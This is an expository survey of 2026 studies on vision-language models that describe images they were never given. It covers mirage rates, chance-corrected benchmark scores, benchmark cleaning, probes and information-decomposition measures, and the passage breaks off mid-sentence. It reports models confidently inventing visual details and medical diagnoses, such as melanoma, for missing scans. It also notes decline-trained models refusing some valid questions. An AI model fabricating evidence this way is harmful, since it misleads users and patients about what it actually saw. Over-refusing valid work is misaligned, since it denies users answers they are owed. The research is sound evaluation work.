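In *Mirage*, a 2026 study from Stanford University, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models questions about images without attaching the images. They call it a mirage when a model describes visual details in its answer without any sign of doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to something it received.

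The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions about missing images, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, bird photographs, licence plates and satellite views. GPT-5 classified each answer by whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither. It averaged more than 60% across the categories for every leading model tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

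The answers were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The judge checked only whether answers expressed doubt, so the rate may also include some confident answers that contained no description.

The wording of the request strongly affected mirage rates. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as is common in benchmark testing, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat products than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but this difference disappeared when the message stated that there was one attachment.

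Asadi and colleagues used the same statement to test medical diagnoses. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photo, 200 times each. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common responses, but diseases were more common overall. These included heart attacks that need immediate treatment and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The user falsely said there was an image, so the model's error was partly to accept that claim. The same could happen by accident if an upload fails but the software still records an attachment.

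### How much of the score remains

Asadi and colleagues then ran ordinary benchmarks without the images, using four models and six tests. The mirage score compares the two results:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. This matters because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* announcement cites top scores on three of these benchmarks as evidence that the model understands medical images: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions with images).

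A high mirage score is not in itself evidence of misbehaviour, because the instructions for most of the benchmarks included "MUST select exactly one answer", so the models were not supposed to decline. The instructions also named the benchmark. In a separate experiment, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training.

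The mirage score also counts lucky guesses as accuracy retained without the images. All 430 VQA-RAD questions used in the study have yes-or-no answers. A model that scored 75% with the images could guess at random without them, get about half right, and still have a mirage score of 67%.

One way to correct for this is to assume that a model either works out the answer or guesses evenly among the options. On a five-option test, a model that works out a share k of the questions has an accuracy of k + (1 − k) × 20%. The ratio of k without images to k with images then equals the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting 20 percentage points from each.

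On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) correctly without images, and 61.5% with them. The mirage score is the ratio of the two, 43.8 / 61.5 = 0.71. Subtracting the 20 points expected from guessing among five options from each accuracy gives a corrected score of 23.8 / 41.5 = 0.57. The table gives both scores for the three benchmarks for which Asadi and colleagues published counts. The first two have five options per question. Asadi and colleagues describe four for MMMU-Pro, so the correction there subtracts 25 points.

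| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
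| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about half of their above-chance performance when they had only the wording of the questions and no images. Gemini 3 Pro kept between a quarter and a third. It had the highest accuracy with images on all three tests and the lowest without them, so for these models better scores with images did not come from better guessing.

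Asadi and colleagues say that accuracy without images was always greater than the extra accuracy that images added, but their counts include two exceptions. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. Adding the images raised those scores by 36.7 and 39.9 points. The claim and the counts may come from different runs.

Another problem is that the MMMU-Pro scores with images may not come from the version of the test that Asadi and colleagues say they used. The test has a ten-option and a four-option version, and they report using 1,730 four-option questions. But their three scores with images match those in Google's results table of November 2025, as transcribed in *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025). On the four-option version, Vals AI measured 83.2% for GPT-5.1, 81.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, which are 6 to 13 points higher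 than the scores Asadi and colleagues report.

The scores with images probably come from published results on the harder version, and the scores without images from the researchers' own runs on the easier one. If so, the mirage scores for MMMU-Pro are too high. Using Vals AI's figures would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.73 to 0.61, or to 0.44 after correcting for chance.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

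ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the questions and answers without the X-rays. On a private test set, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models, some of them many times its size, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

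Like the question-only model that outscored people on VQA, this model had been trained on questions from the same source as the test, while the radiologists presumably had not practised on them. So the result doesn't show that the radiologists read X-rays badly, or that the larger models ignored the images.

A text-only model's high score on ReXVQA is strong evidence against the benchmark as a test of reading X-rays. If two patients' X-rays come with the same question and options, the model has to give the same answer for both, even if only one patient has pneumonia. It can do well only if the benchmark has few such pairs, or if the wording of the questions and options gives clues to the answer. Some of what it learned may be true of patients in general, such as which findings are common, but that isn't enough to diagnose a particular patient.

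### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark builders often remove the image and ask a model to guess, to look for questions that can be answered without it. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. In the guessing condition, they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason.

The model's accuracy fell on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23 of the 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. If the warning made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

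Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers cautiously from the text when it is told the image is missing. When it behaves as if there were an image, they suggest, it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark, such as regularities in how the options were written. Their explanation of this second case is a guess, because they did not examine what happens inside the model. Being told to guess might also make a model reason less.

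A filter that prompts models to guess will miss some questions they can answer without the image. This may be one reason models still scored 45% to 50% on MMMU-Pro without images, even though its questions had passed such a filter. Another is that the filter used text-only models from 2024, while later models know more and may have seen the published questions in training.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose repairing existing benchmarks instead of writing new ones, since any public test eventually ends up in training data. Their method, B-Clean, has each model under comparison answer the whole benchmark without images. It deletes every question that at least one of them got right, and then tests the models with images on the rest. An optional step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer. They applied the method without this step to three benchmarks:

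| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,730 | 2,000 | 1,042 |
| Questions left | 428 | 514 | 240 |
| Share removed | 75.3% | 74.3% | 77.0% |
| Share that three random guessers would remove | 57.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0, 67.1 | 65.5, 41.1 | 61.5, 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 68.0, 68.2 | 65.9, 39.1 | 63.5, 22.1 |
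| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 81.0, 72.8 | 77.8, 52.3 | 68.8, 23.2 |

The fourth row shows how much of this is luck. A model guessing among five options is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers are all wrong on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions. B-Clean would delete the other 48.8%, even if every question were impossible to answer without its image. With ten guessers, it would delete 89%. A fairer filter would ask each model several times, as the filter for MMMU-Pro did, and delete only questions that models answer correctly more often than chance.

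The 77.0% of questions removed from MicroVQA is still well above the 48.8% expected from guessing, so the models did get real help from the wording. The overlap between their answers fits weak hints spread across most of the questions better than a few broken questions. If every model could answer a quarter of the questions from the text and guessed on the rest, the models would average about 40% without images, as they did, but B-Clean would remove only about 62% of the questions. If their correct answers were independent of each other, it would remove 79%, which is much closer to the actual figure. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks, so they probably contain more questions that all the models can answer from the text.

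The scores on the MMMU-Pro questions that remained after cleaning are the study's best evidence that models do use images. None of the three models had answered these questions correctly without images, but with images they got 67% to 73% right, compared with 25% for guessing. If Vals AI's figures are the right starting point, cleaning lowered each model's accuracy by 13 to 16 points, including that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to lose nothing in the table.

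On the MicroVQA questions left after B-Clean's filtering, the models did about as well as random guessing, except GPT-5.1, which did worse. B-Clean keeps only questions that the models guessed wrong, so a model that repeats its usual guess will score below chance. MCB scored below chance on VQA-CP's yes/no questions for a similar reason.

These scores can also make models seem to use images less than they do. GPT-5.1 answered about 185 more MicroVQA questions correctly with images than without. The 240 questions that B-Clean kept account for only 37 of that gain. The other 148 come from questions that it removed, at least some of them because one model made a lucky guess.

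Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping second and third place on both. The gap between them after cleaning was about one point (5 questions) on one benchmark and two points (10 questions) on the other, small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. The researchers say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

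### Do models ignore the images they are given?

Asadi and colleagues claim that current tests often can't show whether a model read the image or inferred the answer without it. They do not claim that models never use images or that high scores are always meaningless.

A correct answer without the image doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it is there. Someone who knows that Cheyenne is the capital of Wyoming will still look at a map of Wyoming if the question includes one. A high mirage score means that a model can answer much of a test correctly without the images, but finer measures are better suited to showing how it answers with them.

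In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirage-like responses in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes its input. They asked two open models, with 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, the same questions with and without the image. They labelled a response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They also rephrased each question several ways and kept cases where the label changed although the image and the question's meaning did not.

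They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the activations. On the rephrased questions, where guessing would give 50%, probes using the main stream of activations reached accuracies of up to 75% for VQA-RAD and 65% for MMMU-Pro. A classifier given only the words of the responses did worse in every case, but sometimes only slightly. For the larger model on MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 57.8% for the probe.

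A second kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97.4% for VQA-RAD. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the model's responses with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come from two mechanisms. In one, which they call textual bias, the model answers from the wording alone. In the other, which they call a spurious image, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. In VQA-RAD, another model classified 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses as impossible for a person to answer without the image, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA.

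They also measured how much the question alone raises a model's probability for the correct answer, compared with a prompt that only asks "What is the answer?" For the smaller model, the MMMU-Pro questions roughly tripled that probability, while the VQA-RAD questions lowered it by about a third. They reason that if the text of a radiology question doesn't help, the model's confident answer must come from somewhere else.

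Coincidence, rather than a false internal picture, could explain this. Many VQA-RAD questions have yes or no answers, so a model will often give the same answer with and without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their account a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. If they are right, removing giveaway wording from tests and training data would prevent only the first kind of mirage.

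### Tests of whether models notice missing evidence

A model that can tell when an image is blank or shows the wrong thing would be more useful than one that answers regardless. Several benchmarks test for this ability by mixing questions that can be answered from the image with questions that can't. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) found that some of these benchmarks reveal which questions are answerable.

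Researchers trained a small classifier on the internal representations of a Qwen model that had received only the question and options, or only the image. From the text alone, the classifier predicted whether a question was answerable with 90.2% accuracy on the benchmark MM-UPD and 68.7% on TUBench. The MM-UPD figure is probably high partly because some of its questions come with options that don't fit them, which a reader can see without the image. TUBench's unanswerable questions about tables were made by blanking out cells, so for those the classifier was right more than 99% of the time from the image alone.

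A model could do well on these tests by learning what an unanswerable question usually looks like, without comparing the question with the image. Many abstention tests also offer "unanswerable" as an option, which signals that declining is allowed.

He and Chen built VAD-R to avoid both problems. It uses unedited photographs. A model wrote questions about them and labelled each one answerable or unanswerable. The researchers deleted questions whose label a text-only classifier could predict, and another model checked the remaining unanswerable ones against the photos. Only 926 of 4,066 passed, and the researchers added 926 answerable questions. A manual check of 100 test questions found 93% labelled correctly. The classifiers did no better than chance on VAD-R, but He and Chen had used a classifier of the same type to choose the questions, so a different type might still find clues.

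He and Chen tested models on unanswerable questions. When asked to answer them, eight open models declined 11.4% of the questions on average, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked instead whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly answered no 78.0% of the time and the closed models 94.9%.

The closed models answered 98.0% of the answerable questions in the first condition, but called nearly a third of them unanswerable in the second. Their overall accuracy at deciding whether to answer still rose from 57.2% to 81.7%. Answering every question would be 50% accurate.

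A small Qwen model's activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions before the model began to answer. A score computed from these activations ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 90% of the time. So the model has information about whether it can answer but mostly doesn't act on it. He and Chen suspect this is because training rewards models for giving answers.

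### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

One remedy is to check a model's answers before the user sees them, without changing the model. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten areas, including cases with blank or unrelated images. Without a check, the models' mirage rates ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%. Their detector uses CLIP to measure how well the question matches the image, and withholds the answer if the match is poor. It reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, and combining it with other checks lowered the rate to as little as 5.9%.

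The other remedy is to train models to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to do so. Training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. The extra penalty for ignoring images, compared with using them perfectly, is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures uncertainty about the answer A, Q is the question and V is the image. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, ignoring the image costs one bit. If the wording already makes yes 95% likely, it costs only about 0.29 bits. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so no training example shows the model what to do with one.

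Ahmed and colleagues first trained each model to match questions with their images. They then trained it on questions with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and the correct response to the last three was to decline. They did this 15 times, with ten different models, and tested the trained models on 1,000 new groups of questions. The mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell every time, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. On MMStar, which they had not used in training, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy.

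Training models to refuse in general did not produce the improvement, so it seems to have come from the examples with blank and wrong images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's X-ray. People also find responses to these images hard to judge, and two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

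The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when they had the right image. One model, trained four times from different random starting points, declined between 3.5% and 25% of the valid questions.

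## Measuring whether a model combined its sources, 2020 to 2026

Modality ablation measures how much a model's score depends on each source, but it can't show whether the model combined two sources or merely used both. Three hypothetical tests could be built around the earlier question of when the train in a photo leaves, with 9:05, 9:15 and 9:40 as equally likely options.

The lookup test is the original question, in which the photo shows the platform and the table lists the times. In an elimination test, the photo rules out one of the two wrong times, for example by showing a clock at 9:10, and a note beside the table rules out the other. In a mixture test, the departure time is in the photo for half of the questions and in the table for the other half, and the other source doesn't help.

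A perfect model scores 100% on all three tests. With only one source, it scores 33% on the lookup test, 50% on the elimination test and 67% on the mixture test. Removing either source lowers the score on every test, although no question in the mixture test requires both. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several measures that try to distinguish such cases.

### The best sum of two parts

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a measure called empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. It replaces a trained model with the closest possible model that scores each answer by adding a number from the text and a number from the image. If f is the original model's score for an answer, the new score for question i and its image is

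EMAP(i) = average of f(text i, every image) + average of f(every text, image i) − average of f(every text, every image)

The last term is there because the first two both include the overall average. Hessel and Lee proved that no other sum comes as close to the original scores, measured by squared error over all pairs of texts and images.

Suppose a test pairs each of two questions, "Is it raining?" and "Is it sunny?", with each of two photos, one rainy and one sunny. A good model gives "yes" a score of +1 when the question fits the photo and −1 when it doesn't. The scores then average zero for each question and for each photo. Adding the question's average to the photo's average gives zero for every pair, so the sum doesn't distinguish yes from no.

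Hessel and Lee checked the method on artificial data in which the right answer depended on how two lists of random numbers multiplied together. A neural network scored 99.0%, and its EMAP version scored 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then applied it to LXMERT, a model from 2019 that was among the best on VQA v2 and GQA. These were its average scores on random samples of 500 questions, in per cent:

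| Test | LXMERT | EMAP version | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

The EMAP scores are close to those of text-only models, which reached 44.3% and 41.1% on the full tests. LXMERT's lead over its EMAP version must therefore come from how it matched particular questions with their photos. This is a good sign, but it shows combining only in the weak sense. As the weather example shows, a sum fails when the question determines what to look for, even if the photo contains every fact needed for the answer, so a large drop under EMAP is no evidence that a model can join facts from separate sources.

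Hessel and Lee also looked at seven tasks that nobody had balanced to force such matching, including predicting the intent behind Instagram posts, the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts. The EMAP version often matched or nearly matched the full model, even when the full model had beaten a simpler one that could only add separate contributions from text and image. These results show that a more flexible model's win is not reliable evidence that its flexibility helped it relate text to image, though researchers often make that argument. Hessel and Lee recommended reporting the best model's EMAP score alongside the usual single-modality baselines.

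EMAP doesn't count elimination as combining evidence. In the elimination test, the photo can lower the score of one wrong time and the note can lower the score of the other, which leaves the right time with the highest total. Adding the two sources' scores therefore gives 100% accuracy, although neither source is enough alone. Ruling out options is a common way to use partial evidence, so a small drop in accuracy under EMAP doesn't show that one source was sufficient.

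The method also requires running the model on every text with every image, which makes 250,000 pairs for 500 questions. Many of these pairs are nonsense, such as a question about a dog's colour next to a photo of an empty kitchen. The method needs the model's score for each possible answer, so it suits tests with a fixed list of answers better than tests in which models write freely.

### How much each source moves the answer

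Other measures estimate how much each source matters. The perceptual score, from 2021, replaces a question's image or text with that of another question and measures how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out that this method suggested models rely more on text, while *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, an ablation study that removed parts of the input, found that the image mattered more. The two conflicting studies had only one model in common, LXMERT.

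Parcalabescu and Frank blame the conflict partly on the use of accuracy. If a model misreads the photo and answers wrongly, it is usually wrong without the photo too, so the photo's measured importance is zero even though the model relied on it. The problem is worse when the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a photo of a dog will also reject it beside a blank image, so its accuracy doesn't change and the photo again appears not to matter.

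MM-SHAP avoids accuracy by measuring changes in the model's output. It divides the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of the image, and hides many random combinations of them. A token's Shapley value, an idea from game theory for sharing a reward fairly among players, is its average effect on the output when it joins the others. The text's share of the total is

T-SHAP = Φ(text) / (Φ(text) + Φ(image))

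where Φ adds up the sizes of the token values for one modality and ignores whether they are positive or negative. If the text tokens have values of 0.3 and −0.1 and the image tokens have values of 0.1 and 0.1, the text's share is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

Parcalabescu and Frank measured six models. CLIP used text and images about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and four versions of ALBEF relied more on the text. Models that neglect one modality therefore don't all neglect the same one. An even split shows only that both sources affected the answer. A model that adds separate scores for the text and the image can have a T-SHAP of 50%, as can one that looks up the platform from the photo in the table. The values also depend on how the model reacts to text with missing words and images with black patches, which it may rarely have seen in training.

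### Information in bits

Partial information decomposition (PID) gives redundancy, uniqueness and synergy exact amounts. The information in a source is the drop in uncertainty about the answer that comes from knowing the source. Learning the answer to a yes/no question is worth 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and learning which of three equally likely times is right is worth 1.58 bits. PID divides the information into redundancy R, a unique part for each source, U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

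information from source 1 alone = R + U₁

information from source 2 alone = R + U₂

information from both together = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one coin lands on heads. The answer is the exclusive-or of two fair bits. Seeing only one coin leaves the chance of "yes" at one half, so that coin gives 0 bits about the answer. None of the parts can be negative, so R and U₁ must both be zero, and the same reasoning for the other coin makes U₂ zero. Both coins together determine the answer and give 1 bit, which must all be synergy. The weather questions have the same structure, with the question and the photo as the two coins.

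The coins are an easy case because three of the four parts are zero. Usually the three equations don't determine the four parts, so researchers need a further definition. Recent studies of multimodal models use one from 2014. It uses every imaginary test in which each source alone has the same relation to the answer as in the real test, but the two sources may relate to each other differently. Synergy is the information that the two sources together give in the real test, minus the least they give in any imaginary test. With the coins, one imaginary test has a third, unrelated toss as its answer, so the least is 0 bits and the synergy is 1 bit.

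This definition can be applied to the three train tests and compared with ablation and EMAP:

| Test | One source alone | Both sources | EMAP version | Synergy, out of 1.58 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 33% | 100% | 33% | 1.58 |
| Elimination | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mixture | 67% | 100% | 100% | 0.79 |

Unlike EMAP, PID detects the combining in the elimination test. But it also finds synergy in the mixture test, where one source always contains the whole answer. In one of the imaginary versions of that test, the photo and the table both contain the time for the same half of the questions, and neither helps with the other half. Together they give only 0.79 bits, and PID counts the difference from 1.58 bits as synergy. A benchmark can therefore have a high synergy figure even if none of its questions requires two sources.

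### Two large studies of synergy

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied PID to 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They ran each model on multiple-choice questions with the full input, with random noise replacing the image, and with noise replacing the text. The noise matched the average and spread of the model's usual internal representation of the input it replaced. A small neural network then estimated the four parts from the three sets of answer probabilities.

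They used four benchmarks: MMBench for general visual reasoning, POPE for whether an object is in a photo, Reefknot for relations between objects, and PMC-VQA for medical images. Redundancy and the image's unique part were small, so the main difference was between synergy and the text's unique part. Synergy was high on MMBench and POPE. On Reefknot and PMC-VQA it was much lower, the text's unique part was higher, and accuracy was typically 20% to 30% lower.

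On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). The correlations were weaker on Reefknot (0.36) and PMC-VQA (0.43). Some model families, such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, had relatively high synergy on both kinds of benchmark, while others, such as Google's Gemma 3, got more of their information from the text. Xiu and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and tracked its synergy during training. Synergy stayed low while they trained only the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, and rose once they also trained the language model on questions and instructions about images.

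PID here describes the model's prediction, not the correct answer, so a model that combines an image and a question to reach a wrong answer still has high synergy. The multiple-choice format also largely determines where the image's contribution appears. The answer is a letter and the options are part of the text, so when noise replaces the text, the model can't tell from the image what "B" stands for. In Xiu and colleagues' example about a car and a window, all four models then gave each option a probability of 25%.

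If the image alone gives no information about the letter, redundancy and the image's unique part are both zero under the equations. Synergy then equals the information that the image adds to the text, which is close to what ablation measures. As expected, synergy on MMBench and POPE closely tracked the loss of accuracy when Xiu and colleagues removed the images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74.

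One example from Xiu and colleagues shows how far their estimates can be from ordinary ideas of combining. Asked which state a map shows, Gemma 3 favoured Vermont when it had only the text, but correctly answered Massachusetts when it had the map. The estimated synergy was zero, which Xiu and colleagues interpret as the image overriding a bad guess without the model fusing the two sources. Still, the model needed the text for the question and the image to identify the state.

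Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, repeated the analysis with 20 models on six benchmarks. MMStar joined the group with high synergy, and MMMU joined the group dominated by text. On the high-synergy tests, the families that relied more on both sources lost between 7.0 and 15.5 points without the images, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian, another open family, lost at most 5.1. On the other three tests, no model lost more than 3.8 points. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy in per cent and information in bits:

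| Model | MMBench, with images | MMBench, without | Synergy | Text's unique part | MMMU, with images | MMMU, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 91.3 | 78.5 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 59.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91.9 | 79.5 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 62.4 | 60.5 |
| Cambrian-34B | 79.6 | 74.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 49.4 | 48.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 84.1 | 83.2 | 0.15 | 1.78 | 57.4 | 57.1 |

Gemma3-27B answered 83.2% of MMBench correctly without the images, so they contributed almost nothing to its score. Its mirage score would be 0.99. Even on the high-synergy tests, each model kept most of its score without the images. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 53.0% on MMStar without images, although that benchmark was filtered to remove questions that could be answered from text alone.

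The bit values are not reliable as absolute amounts. POPE's questions have yes/no answers, so two sources can't give more than 1 bit of information about the answer, but the four estimated parts add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. The match with the ablation results suggests that the estimates can still rank models sensibly, but a difference of a few tenths of a bit between two models means little.

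Fang and colleagues also tested three models that take video and sound, using questions about music videos that should need both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. They kept the question fixed and decomposed the information from the video and the sound. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the video's unique part was 1.42 bits, the sound's was 0.65 and synergy was 0.32. Removing the sound lowered that model's score from 62.0% to 58.0% and the other two models' scores by two points or less. The low synergy here means that the sound added little to what these models could answer from the video.

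Fang and colleagues tested whether PID is more informative than ablation by using each to choose training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, giving extra weight to questions for which the text and image together looked promising but synergy was still low. The model then scored 64.3% on MMStar, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 63.0% when they chose examples with a simple ablation measure. The 1.3-point advantage over ablation has a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4. On Gemma3-12B, the same method lowered the MMStar score from 56.2% to 54.3%. PID seems to add a little to ablation, but only for some models.

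### A different estimate of the same quantities

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reached an apparently opposite result. They tested two seven-billion-parameter LLaVA models on six kinds of GQA question. Just before the answer, synergy made up under 2% of the information, while about 6% was unique to the image and about 82% was unique to the text.

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers measured. Xiu and colleagues treated the original image and text as the two sources, while Wu and colleagues used the model's internal representations of the image and question at each layer. As the model processes the question, information from the image flows into the question's representation. By the last layer, a fact that came from the image is stored with the question words, so PID counts it as text.

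Wu and colleagues tested this by blocking the path from the image to the question. More information then stayed unique to the image, and synergy rose, so their 82% doesn't mean that the models guessed from the wording. The estimators also differ. Wu and colleagues compressed the representations and reshaped them to fit a Gaussian distribution, for which exact formulas exist, and they describe the result as a stable proxy for the true decomposition. One study can therefore report more than a bit of synergy and another almost none without contradicting each other, and a synergy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as the sources.

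### Diagnosing one question at a time

Measures for a whole benchmark can't identify the questions that need both sources. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works with single questions. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b))

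where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The multimodal version, M3IRT, treats models as the test-takers. It runs them with and without the image and the question, and splits ability and difficulty into a basic part, an image part, a text part and a part that counts only when the model has both.

SRCoD, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a second kind of evidence. For each question, it estimates redundancy, uniqueness and synergy from the image, the text and the correct answer, then adjusts the estimate to fit the results of 14 models under four conditions. It gives less weight to vague starting estimates than to clear ones.

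Suppose the fitted chance of a correct answer is 25% from the options alone, 30% with the image, 35% with the question and 90% with both. SRCoD's synergy score is the gain over the better single source, 90 − 35 = 55 points. Its redundancy score is what the weaker source adds to the options, 30 − 25 = 5 points. The text score is 5 and the image score is −5. Synergy has by far the highest score, so SRCoD labels the question synergistic.

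Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with those of their human annotators on 3,000 questions, with 100% meaning a match on every question.

| Method | What it uses | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | Nothing | 25.0% |
| Information estimate alone | The question's content and its answer | 34.6% |
| Raw differences in accuracy | Models' results | 41.5% |
| Ordinary item response theory | Models' results | 46.2% |
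| M3IRT | Models' results | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | Both | 61.3% |

SRCoD did best on all three benchmarks, but it still disagreed with people on almost four questions in ten. Some of the disagreement reflects noise in the human labels, since the annotators agreed only moderately. The information estimate alone did worse than random labelling on a measure that weights the four labels equally (0.205 against 0.239), which is a reason for caution about using PID on single questions. Zhang and colleagues used a different estimator from the ones in the studies of 20 and 26 models, so their result doesn't carry over directly.

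Methods based on models' results also depend on which models take part. When Zhang and colleagues used only four or six of the 14 models, M3IRT's agreement with people dropped clearly, while SRCoD's stayed closer to its level with all 14. The models' weaknesses can still distort SRCoD's results. For example, if most of the models read molecular diagrams badly, they may fail with the diagram alone but succeed once the question gives them a hint, in which case SRCoD will overestimate the synergy.

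### When one image out of several is enough

The same problem arises when a question comes with several images. Removing all of them shows whether the model needs images, but not whether it needs more than one. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) examined 32,688 such items from 19 public benchmarks. One image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%, for a total of 24.2%.

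They first removed 545 items that four open models all answered correctly from one image, whatever the order of the options. This is a much stricter criterion for removal than B-Clean's, which deletes a question after a single lucky guess. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then independently answered each remaining item from the text alone and from all the images, and named a single sufficient image if there was one. A person settled disagreements. On a sample of 1,000 items, two human reviewers agreed with the final verdict 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time, so the procedure was about as reliable as a second reviewer.

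The share of items answerable from one image or the text alone varied widely across the benchmarks. It was 55.8% in MaRVL, whose items ask whether a statement about a pair of images is true. A false statement is often wrong about one of the images, so a reader can reject it without seeing the other. Cho and colleagues also found items with other faults, such as ambiguous questions and wrong labels. In all, 32.8% of the items across the benchmarks did not test reasoning over several images as posed.

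To see whether models benefit from these shortcuts, Cho and colleagues turned some or all of the images grey. They then calculated the recovery ratio:

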